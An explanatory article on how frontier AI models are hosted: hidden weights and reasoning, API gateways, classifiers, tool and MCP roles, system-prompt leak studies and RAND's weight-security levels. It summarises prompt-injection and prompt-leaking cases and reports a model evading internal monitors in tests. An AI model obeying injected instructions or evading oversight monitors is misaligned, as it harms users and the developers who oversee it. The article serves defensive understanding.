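# Keeping a frontier AI model's internals out of its users' reach: how hosted deployment works and what it achieves

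## What is kept from users, and why?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI systems can do. Most people who use one never have a copy of it. The developer runs the model on its own servers or ones rented from a cloud company, and users send it text, images or files over the internet and receive an answer. ChatGPT users do this through a web page. Companies that build the model into their own software use an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests a program may send to the model and the replies it gets. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through an interface, while its weights stay on servers they do not control. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

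### What a model consists of

A language model is a mathematical function that produces text. Its weights are the numbers in that function that training adjusted until it predicted text well. A frontier model has many billions of them. Its architecture specifies how many layers of arithmetic there are, how large each one is, and how the results of one layer feed into the next. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough hardware can run the model. They can also change how it behaves by training it further.

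Inference means running a trained model on an input. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through the model's layers in order. The intermediate values are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with the input. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a far higher logit than almost any other token. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

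Most deployed models also have a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer or an application builder places in the model's input and that the end user does not usually see. Many recent models also produce reasoning (a "chain of thought"), which is text that works through the problem before the answer. It can be much longer than the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a 2025 model produced 148 tokens in response to a request for a joke, and 128 of those were reasoning that the customer did not see.

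Tools are functions that a model can call while it works on a request. The same guide gives the example of a customer asking about the weather in Paris. The model outputs a request for the temperature at a given latitude and longitude, the customer's program looks it up and sends it back, and the model writes its reply. The customer runs this tool, so they can see everything it does. A hosted tool, such as web search or code execution, runs on the provider's servers, and the customer sees only what the provider returns.

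Hunter's working draft *Releasing the Source Code of Language Models via Conversational Access* uses "internals" to mean a model's architecture, weights, inference procedure, system prompts and hyper-parameters (settings chosen by people rather than learned in training). Activations, logits and unedited reasoning should be included too, since they arise inside the computation and customers of a hosted service seldom get them in full.

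### What a hosted service shows

| Part of the system | Customer of a typical hosted service | Person running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No access | The complete files |
| Architecture and size | Often no disclosure | Readable from the files |
| Activations | No access | Every value at every layer |
| Logits | No access, or probabilities for a few leading tokens | The full set at every step |
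| Reasoning | A summary or nothing, often with an encrypted copy | The raw text, if the model produces any |
| System prompt | An application builder sees its own; end users usually see none | Full control |
| Tools | Results from hosted tools; full view of the customer's own | Full view of any tool that person runs |
| Answer | The text, unless a filter stops it | The text |

Companies' practices vary most in the architecture row. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and six of them (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points for basic model information, which includes size and architecture. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones in every area, but three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) still ranked in the bottom half overall. A downloadable model file reveals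 the architecture but not what data the developer trained on.

The large providers now handle reasoning in similar ways. OpenAI states in its current developer documentation that it does not expose raw reasoning but that customers can request a summary. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that the company's newer models return no readable reasoning by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar default, in which Gemini models return only the final output unless the customer requests a summary. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including the part customers cannot read. They also supply an encrypted reasoning block, which the customer can send back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

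AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* says that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking to customers, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary. Developers who run OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, can read its raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being".

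### Isolating the internals and containing the model

Keeping users away from a model's internals is a different task from limiting the model's access to other systems. A hosted model with web search, email and code execution can affect many systems even though its weights never leave the data centre. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on a computer with no network connection can inspect and alter every weight, but the model cannot reach any other system.

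Containment, the second task, relies on measures such as sandboxes (closed environments for running code), restricted network access and human approval of risky actions. Some safeguards serve both tasks. For example, limiting the data that can leave a protected network would hinder both a thief trying to steal the weights and a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. But hosted deployment handles only the first task, so a developer that also wants containment has to build it separately.

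### The GPT-3 API

Companies had sold software over the internet for years before anyone did so with a large language model. OpenAI at first released weights gradually. In 2019, it was unsure whether people would use its GPT-2 model for purposes such as phishing emails, so it released small versions first, watched for misuse, and published the full weights after observing no significant harm. OpenAI (2024) gave this account in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was gathering views on open weights.

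OpenAI took a different course with GPT-3, launching an API as a private beta in June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Customers could try its "text in, text out" interface on almost any task in English. Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky it was and who its end users would be. The company promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

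These reviews responded to the difficulty of predicting how people will use a general-purpose model. The owner of a narrow system can decide beforehand what it is for. Google's cloud service for image analysis, for instance, offered facial recognition only for certain celebrities. OpenAI argued that because it could not predict how people would use GPT-3, it was safer to begin with an API and widen access over time than to release a model it could not later adjust.

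### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named a general approach to deployment and gave the GPT-3 API as an early example. Under structured access, the developer controls how users interact with an AI system. This is meant to prevent harmful use, whether or not the harm is intended, and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

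He uses the term "use controls" for the measures that serve the first aim. Some are part of the software, such as training that leaves a model unable to do certain things or makes it refuse to do them. Others are procedural. To stop a language model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its users and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. The second aim calls for modification and reproduction controls, which protect the use controls. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes the weights, a user can retrain the model until it complies.

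This rests on an argument about what kind of thing a model is. A file of weights is information that people can read and copy, but on the right computer it is also a tool. Shevlane compares access to the tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Earlier debates about responsible publication had asked which information to release, but he argues that when a technology has both good and bad uses, no amount of information enables only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive outputs and so released the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute for that code online had the full chatbot, and the rest could not get any text from it. Information is also hard to control because its owner cannot take it back and recipients can pass it on.

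Structured access does not strictly require the cloud. Shevlane also considers local deployment, in which the model runs on the user's hardware with built-in protections. A developer can distil the model into a smaller one with a simpler structure, which conceals the original design. It can add weights that leave performance unchanged but make the model fail if anyone alters them. Or it can train the model to work well only when the user supplies a secret key. He still considers local deployment difficult, because the developer cannot watch what happens on someone else's computer, and he would reserve it for cases such as self-driving vehicles, which cannot rely on a constant connection.

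When a model runs in the cloud, the developer can require a login, limit the number of queries, offer different users different capabilities, monitor use, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. The developer can also change these rules after release, which is the main thing it could not do if it had published the weights. Users have no local copy to modify. Copying is still possible, because a customer can train a new model on the answers (distillation), and someone may steal the weights from the server.

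One objection to hosted deployment is that it concentrates power in the company that owns the servers. Shevlane responds with a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld: a person who downloads an unrestricted model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. Open release therefore does not give the public a say in common rules for the technology. That seems right, but it only shows a limit of open release and gives no reason to trust the developer. Shevlane accepts this. He wants governments or independent bodies to set standards for access, and outside researchers to be able to run tests on models they cannot download.

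### Why developers do it

Safety is one of four reasons for a company to host a model. OpenAI publicly gave three of them in 2020: sales would pay for its research, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could otherwise have used them, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. The fourth is trade secrecy. Shevlane notes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that laboratories, especially commercial ones, may keep models private to maintain a competitive edge.

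The safety reason has some merit. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and it pointed out that the same hackers could have run downloaded weights without using its servers. This is OpenAI's own account, written for an agency that was considering policy on open weights, but the technical point is sound.

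The hardware reason explains why a small business would rather rent a model than run one, but not why a developer would refuse the weights to an organisation that has the machines. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020), so at least one customer with ample hardware wanted the technology and could negotiate for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) observed that OpenAI, which had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse, now wanted to sell the technology to businesses.

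All four reasons favor keeping the weights on the server and charging for access. A company would do this whether it cared only about misuse or only about profit, so its decision to host a model and its own explanation are both poor evidence of which reason motivated it.

OpenAI has given several reasons for hiding its models' reasoning. When it introduced its o1 reasoning models in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on its models' reasoning, and he was unhappy with the decision as someone who builds on these models. OpenAI's 2025 guide for developers gives safety as the only reason. Its current documentation says that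 it discards encrypted reasoning blocks in certain cases, such as when a customer moves them to another organisation's account, and describes these rules as one of its safeguards against distillation. All of these reasons may be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

Motives are easier to judge when they would lead to different decisions. Turning away a paying customer costs money, so a refusal on safety grounds is better evidence of concern about misuse than hosting is, although fear of bad publicity could produce the same refusal. Withholding a model's size suggests trade secrecy, since a parameter count is more useful to a competitor than to a would-be abuser, who could do very little with it. The motive for hiding raw reasoning is harder to judge. OpenAI lets people read the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, which suggests that it considers unedited reasoning safe enough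 to show for at least some models. It might still consider it too dangerous to show for its most capable models, but those are also the models whose reasoning a competitor would most like to have.

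## What stands between a user's request and the model?

Suppose a traveller opens an airline's website and asks its assistant to move a Friday flight to Saturday. The airline built the assistant on another company's hosted model. The request goes from the traveller's browser to the airline's server, then to the model provider, where it passes through a gateway, safety classifiers and a router before reaching the machines that run the model. The answer returns through more classifiers. Providers arrange these parts differently, and outsiders know the arrangement mainly from developer documentation and what appears in the replies.

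### The airline's server and the provider's gateway

The traveller's browser sends the message to the airline's server and has no direct contact with the model provider. The server, which has already identified the traveller from the login, builds a longer request containing the name of a model, the conversation so far, a system prompt and a list of tools. It also attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the airline as a customer. The sample code in OpenAI's *Safety checks* puts the key in a header, separate from the text the model will read.

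*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of what system prompts contain, describes them as the main means of control for teams that build products on a language model. They set the assistant's identity, tools and output format, and specify when it should refuse or escalate a request. The airline's prompt might limit the assistant to bookings and baggage and have it hand complaints to staff. The provider receives all of this text. A system prompt makes the model more likely to refuse a request, but can't block anything by itself.

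Each tool definition gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. A tool called change_booking, for instance, might take a new flight number. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's software inserts these definitions into the system message, in a format that its models learned in training. The definitions take up space in the model's input, and the customer pays for them as input tokens.

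The gateway is the server that receives the airline's request. It uses the API key to find the airline's account, checks that the account is within its limits, logs the request and passes it on. It can reject a request that has an unknown key, comes from a customer who has sent too many, or asks for a model the customer isn't approved to use. OpenAI, for example, ties access to its less restricted cybersecurity models to a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product. The gateway also hides the system behind it, since the airline sends its requests to one web address and doesn't learn which machines handle them.

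An API key identifies the airline but not the traveller, so OpenAI recommends that customers add a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user. They can make one by scrambling an email address or an internal user number. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and if an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk ones, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. A few abusive travellers could therefore cause the airline to lose access to GPT-5. With safety identifiers, OpenAI can block those travellers instead. However, OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an identifier, and the airline has to stop blocked travellers from opening new accounts.

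### Input classifiers and the router

An input classifier is a smaller model or program that labels a request before the main model answers it. A request to an airline's assistant to change a flight should pass easily. But the model behind the assistant can also write software and explain laboratory methods, so the provider has to look for dangerous requests that have nothing to do with air travel.

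Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists four named categories of request that its classifiers can decline, plus a general one for other harms. The four are cyber attacks, biological harm, requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and work that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The company therefore uses classifiers to protect its business as well as the public.

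A declined request produces a normal response with an empty answer, a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category, so an airline whose program checks only for error codes could show the traveller a blank reply. Anthropic's sample refusal includes a one-sentence explanation, but not a risk score or the words that caused the refusal. Withholding these details makes it harder for an attacker to adjust a request until it passes, but also for an honest customer to find out what went wrong. Anthropic charges for refusals involving biology, competing models and reasoning extraction, even though the customer gets no output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measures few false alarms in these categories.

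The model itself can also refuse a request because of its training. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that both kinds of refusal have the same stop reason, and that the category identifies which classifier blocked the request. The distinction is useful to developers because a clearer system prompt may fix a refusal by the model, but they have no control over the provider's classifier.

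The router may send a request to the model the customer named, or to a different one if a classifier has flagged it. Anthropic generally leaves this choice to customers, who can ask the API to retry declined requests on whichever model Anthropic recommends for that category, or name up to three fallback models that they have tested. The reply includes the name of the model that answered. Once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later requests in it go straight to that model for about an hour, so that the customer doesn't pay for an attempt that would probably fail again. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and does not keep the messages for this purpose.

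OpenAI automatically reroutes some flagged requests to another model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which covers its coding tool Codex, the request logs and a notice to the user show which model responded. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an independent blog post from April, Vaughan (2026) reported that the whole request went to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills, and that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account.

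Routing lets a provider answer a suspicious request with a less capable model. It also means a business may test one model and then get answers from another. The business can read the model's name in the reply, but without access to the weights, it has to trust the provider that the name is correct.

### The inference servers

The inference servers hold the weights and run the model. They receive the system prompt, tool definitions and conversation as tokens, and return new tokens. At this stage, a refusal is text that the model has learned to produce. Information about the account can also affect refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model so that OpenAI can make its refusals more conservative for users flagged by the company as potentially high risk.

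The airline sees none of this calculation except a summary of the reasoning, if the provider offers one. In our example, the servers' first output isn't an answer for the traveller, because the model first needs data from the airline's database on which Saturday flights have seats.

### Where the tools run

The model can only request a tool, and a separate program has to run it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls this a contract in which the application specifies the available operations and the model determines when to use them.

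Most tools run on the customer's machines, and Anthropic says that such tools make up the vast majority of its tool traffic. For the Saturday flight, the model would first produce a request for find_flights with a date and destination, and the provider would return this request to the airline and stop. The airline's code searches its database, then sends the provider a second request containing the original conversation, the model's tool request and the list of flights. The model then produces a request for change_booking, and the airline's code makes the change and sends back a confirmation. After receiving the confirmation, the model writes its reply to the traveller.

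Each round trip is a new API request, so it goes through the gateway again and counts towards the airline's limits. Each time, the airline's code can also check that the traveller owns the booking, that the fare allows changes and that the traveller has agreed to any fee, and it can reject the tool request if any check fails. The model receives the tool's description and whatever the tool returns, but not this code or the database password. If find_flights returns a passenger's full record when a list of times would be enough, the extra data goes to the provider as well.

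OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. Its example is a refund tool that takes no order number because the application supplies the number in code. An airline could do the same with booking references. If change_booking always acts on the booking that the logged-in traveller has open, nobody can persuade the model to change a stranger's flight by supplying a different reference. OpenAI's stated aim is to reduce the burden on the model, but the practice also makes the tool safer. The company's "strict" setting does less for security. It makes the model's arguments, such as a flight number, match the required format, but it doesn't check whether the traveller is allowed to take that flight.

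If the airline turns on Anthropic's web search, a hosted tool, so that the assistant can answer questions about airport strikes, the model may search several times within a single API request. The reply records the searches and their results, but the searches have usually finished by the time the airline can read it. The airline therefore has less work to do but also less opportunity to stop a bad search.

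Code execution carries more risk than search, because a program can try to contact other computers. OpenAI's hosted containers (isolated environments in which programs run) have no outbound network access by default. To allow it, an administrator has to list the permitted destinations for the whole organisation and the developer has to set a network policy in the individual request, so a mistake in an application's code can't open a connection on its own.

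A tool's name doesn't always show where it runs. OpenAI lets developers run its shell tool, which executes typed commands, either on their own machines or in an OpenAI container. Developers who run it locally have to isolate it, and OpenAI warns them to restrict the commands and keep a log. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a combination of the two. The model writes a short JavaScript program that coordinates several tool calls, and OpenAI runs the program in a fresh, isolated environment, while the customer's application still runs the customer's tools.

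Passwords generally stay with whoever runs the tool, but there is an exception when the provider calls a third party for the customer.

| Tool | Where it runs | Who holds the password |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's booking function | The airline's servers | The airline |
| Web search hosted by the provider | The provider's servers | The provider; the airline needs only its API key |
| A hotel company's tool, called by the airline | The hotel company's servers | The airline holds an access token, and the hotel company checks it |
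| A hotel company's tool, called by the provider | The hotel company's servers | The airline obtains the token, and the provider passes it on |

The last arrangement requires the most trust. The customer's application has to obtain the access token and include it in every request because OpenAI doesn't store it, according to *OpenAI Responses API mcp tool*, a page by the software vendor Zuplo that draws on OpenAI's guide. That limits how long OpenAI holds the token, but the token still passes through OpenAI's systems each time.

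### Roles in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that the person uses, such as the airline's assistant. It creates clients, which are small connectors that each communicate with exactly one MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it is separate from the servers that run the model.

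Suppose the airline connects its assistant to a hotel company and a car-hire company. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each company's server only what it needs, so the hotel company receives a city and dates but not the traveller's choice of car. The specification says servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host controls which servers may connect and obtains the traveller's consent, and a server can reject a call that lacks the right credentials.

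These rules depend on how well the host applies them. The protocol has no way to check whether text is necessary for a task, so if the model puts a passport number into the arguments of a hotel search, the hotel company will receive it unless the host blocks it. Text from a server can also affect the model. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a developer asked an AI assistant to look at open issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One issue contained hostile instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private files. Separating the servers would not have prevented this, because the hostile text and the private data were both in the model's input.

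Companies can split the host's work. When OpenAI connects to a remote MCP server for a customer, OpenAI makes the tool calls, and the customer decides whether they run automatically or need approval. For servers behind a company's firewall, OpenAI offers a tunnel that avoids exposing them to the public internet.

The July 2026 version of the standard makes it easier to control tool calls at a gateway, because each request now has to carry the type of action and the name of the tool in its headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company's gateway can therefore use the headers alone to allow a tool that looks up bookings and block one that issues refunds. The new version also binds a client's credentials to the service that issued them, so the client can't use them with another service.

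Under the new version, the protocol no longer tracks sessions. If a tool has to remember something between calls, the project recommends that it issue a handle, such as a code for an unfinished hotel booking, which the model passes back as an argument. The project prefers this to a hidden session because the handle is visible to the model, which can use it across several tools. But anything visible to the model may also end up in its output, so a hotel company shouldn't treat possession of the handle as proof that someone is allowed to change the booking.

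### Output classifiers and the streamed reply

After the airline's system changes the booking, the model writes a confirmation. Providers usually offer streaming, which sends a reply in small pieces as the model produces them. The traveller can start reading almost immediately, but may see the start of the reply before the provider has checked all of it.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that monitor a response as it streams and can end it with a refusal. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial answer when this happens, but by then the text has already reached the developer's server and Anthropic can't take it back. If the developer has set up a fallback model, that model can continue from the partial text in the same stream. Without streaming, Anthropic removes the partial answer and the fallback model starts again.

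When a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can also delay the stream while it runs additional checks. If the reply fails them, the user receives none of it. This is safer than interrupting a reply that has already begun, but the user has to wait, so OpenAI suggests that developers display a loading symbol. An OpenAI help page shows messages that people may see in such cases, including an offer to retry with a faster model that may be less capable of handling complex requests and a notice that OpenAI can't show the content.

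These classifiers mostly look for dangerous requests and answers. Providers have also started to monitor what models do with their tools. In September 2026, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against the developer's intentions) to all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra for outside customers. If the airline used Astra, this monitoring would cover the request to change the booking as well as the final message. OpenAI says the monitoring takes significant computing power. It also reports that the model sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in tests where it was instructed to do so.

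The traveller sees a sentence confirming the Saturday flight. The airline receives more, including the tool requests, the number of tokens used and the name of the model that answered.

### Strong and weak boundaries

These layers don't all protect information equally well. The weights are strongly protected because no API request returns them. A thief would have to break into the provider's systems or get help from an insider. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, recommends restricting the weights to authorised staff, giving third parties outputs through an API, and using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. None of these measures depends on the model's behaviour, so someone who persuaded the airline's assistant to ignore all its instructions would still not get the weights.

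*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), applies a similar idea to the developer's own staff. It proposes limiting the number of people who can access the weights without anyone else's approval. Researchers would do their ordinary work on the model through interfaces, which the company could then secure. For outside users, the paper recommends monitoring use of the model and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups. For both staff and outside users, an interface that accepts only a few kinds of request leaves engineers with fewer routes of attack to block.

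The airline's passwords and booking code are also well protected if they stay on its own servers, because the model can't repeat what it never received.

The system prompt and tool descriptions are weakly protected, because they are part of the model's input and a model can repeat any text in its input. A narrow API doesn't help much, because it restricts the types of request but not what people can ask in ordinary language. Labels mark some of the text as coming from the developer and some as coming from the user, but Serpa and colleagues describe these labels as conventions. The model processes everything as one stream of tokens. Training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions makes it more resistant to requests for this text, but it can still fail when someone asks in a way that the training didn't anticipate.

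### How often system prompts leak

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. Of these, 1,064 (about 89%) revealed their system prompts. The rate on individual platforms ranged from 81% to 93.5%.

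The researchers didn't have the real prompts for comparison, so they asked the developers to confirm their findings where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed that it was a system prompt. A model could conceivably invent the same false prompt seven times, so this method might overcount a little. But overcounting seems unlikely to explain such high rates on all six platforms, and every platform acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classified the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability.

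About 52% of the leaking applications had system prompts that told the model not to reveal its instructions. This figure alone doesn't show whether such warnings help, because the applications that didn't leak may have used them more often. But even if all 136 applications that didn't leak had contained a warning, about 80% of the applications with warnings would still have leaked.

Serpa and colleagues tested models rather than finished applications. They took 363 text models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one API, and gave each a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction to protect it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to obtain each code, and succeeded with 296 models (about 82%). The researchers discarded 17 others and were still working on the remaining 50 when they reported their results, so those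 50 have not been shown to be secure.

The 82% figure is narrower than it might seem. The researchers counted a model as leaking if it revealed the code even once, however many times it had refused before. The code was a random string, and they caution that a model that reveals one might not reveal something recognisably sensitive, such as a bank password. Their list also included cheap models and models tuned for role-play, so 82% isn't an estimate for frontier models. Still, both studies found that most of the systems they tested could be made to reveal a secret in the system prompt, even though they used different targets and definitions of a leak.

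Tool descriptions leak too. Of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues examined, 5.1% revealed details of their workflows, such as which tools they called and with what arguments. Serpa and colleagues point to public GitHub collections of system prompts from more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit. These collections also include details of how the products' tools are connected.

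For most applications, the harm from a leak is commercial. Every leaked prompt in the study by Yang and colleagues contained the application's main instructions, which a competitor could use to copy the application. More serious leaks were rarer, with private documents appearing in 4.7% of the leaking applications and developers' personal details in 2.9%. In 0.8%, mostly on one platform, the prompts contained the platform's own rules for resisting attacks, which could help someone get around them.

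Another 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed access secrets such as API keys. One was a popular travel-planning application whose developer had put the key for a map service in the system prompt so the model could plan routes. Anyone who obtained the prompt could have used the map service at the developer's expense. A customer-run tool would have avoided this, because the developer's code could have added the key after the model called the tool. Some companies sell products that do this automatically. NVIDIA (2026) says its OpenShell software removes any credentials supplied by code in an agent's sandbox and adds the real ones at the gateway, so the real ones never reach the agent.

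OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. The advice against relying on it for security matters even when the prompt contains nothing confidential. Serpa and colleagues describe a California car dealership whose AI sales assistant agreed in 2023 to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, after a customer told it to agree with everything he said. They recommend enforcing important rules outside the model, with fixed checks in ordinary code. An airline that wants to cap refunds, for example, should put the limit in its booking system, where no conversation can change it.

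Yang and colleagues compared seven defences for the prompt itself. Adding instructions to the prompt left the applications useful but gave limited protection. Filtering the output or replacing the prompt's text with learned numbers protected it better but made the applications less useful. To find out why instructions fail, they studied the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In successful attacks, attention shifted early in the reply from the warning to the attacker's request.

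To counter this shift, they added a short series of learned numbers after the warning. This protected prompts about as well as the strongest existing methods and left the applications over 33% more usable on average than those methods did. But using these numbers means feeding them directly into the model rather than sending them as text, and training them requires access to the model's internals. An airline that can only send text through an API therefore depends on the provider to offer the defence.

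## How are the weights protected inside the data centre?

The API never returns a model's weights, but the servers that process requests have to hold them. An intruder who takes control of one of these servers has got past the gateway and the classifiers, and can copy the weights out unless something stops that much data from leaving the data centre.

### Why inference servers are exposed

A provider can encrypt the weights in storage, which makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the US, recommends hardware-based encryption for this in *Securing the AI Lifecycle*. But a server has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory even the machine's operator can't read, makes the decrypted copy harder to reach. Irregular, a security company, notes that inference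 inside such an environment still works on unencrypted weights.

A hosted model can't be kept on a computer with no network connection, as a company might keep its most valuable documents, because it has to answer customers all day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day. An intruder can try to hide stolen data in that traffic.

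The weights are worth this effort because they contain the results of training. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only the hardware and the architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. Running it would cost an estimated sum of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief could then use the model unmonitored and train it to stop refusing requests.

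Defenders also have some advantages. Frontier models take up terabytes, so copying one takes time and produces a lot of traffic. Most staff can also work through interfaces that don't let them copy the weights. Neither advantage applies to the architecture. RAND points out that it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take away, and many employees need to know it.

### RAND's five security levels

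RAND's 2024 report gave companies and governments a shared vocabulary for weight security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of attack vectors, which are ways of getting at the weights, such as bribing an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery. The list has 38 distinct entries, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was likely to emerge, or if several experts said they knew of cases that weren't public.

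The researchers then sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and asked the experts how feasible each attack would be for each group. The scores are rough averages of informed opinions, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The scores don't measure how often attacks succeed.

From this work came five security levels, which Rinberg and colleagues summarise as follows.

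| Level | Attacks that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the same kind of institution |

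Under the more cautious definition of SL5, someone could "plausibly" claim that the system would stop such operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the opponent at this level as comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They would have years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state had built up over decades.

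### Controls for SL3 and NIST's draft

A security level describes a result, and RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for achieving the middle level. They are aimed at 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a company that already uses the catalogue has less to learn. RAND designed the controls so that companies can add them in stages over six to 12 months.

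SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, so a company could apply all 262 controls and still lose its weights to a determined state. The time estimate comes from the framework's designers, and a company with many old systems or several data centres might need longer.

In July 2026, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), and took comments until 25 September. The draft responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for security standards. It adapts NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, which divides a system into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. The access zone, which connects the system to outside networks, has a much larger role in an AI data centre because members of the public don't usually send requests to a laboratory's supercomputer.

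The draft identifies threats and makes basic recommendations, which NIST intends to develop into guidelines later. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project, although an attacker could use any of them to reach the weights. NIST has also given RAND's levels some attention. The agenda that NIST (2026) published for a workshop on AI data centre security lists talks on RAND's SL3 work and the SL5 standard.

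### Weight enclaves

The SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The standard's first draft, dated March 2026, focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as special buildings and new chips.

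The draft proposes a research network with no connection to outside networks, including the internet. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Within the network, weight enclaves contain all the machines that can directly access the weights of the most capable models. Training, inference and fine-tuning take place in an enclave, which runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Researchers work in the wider network and use the model through an API. Any experiments that a company lets AI models run also take place outside the enclave.

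A hardware limit on outgoing data protects each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to hold even if the company fails to detect a theft. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and any transfer that exceeds the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a disk carried by hand. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open problem.

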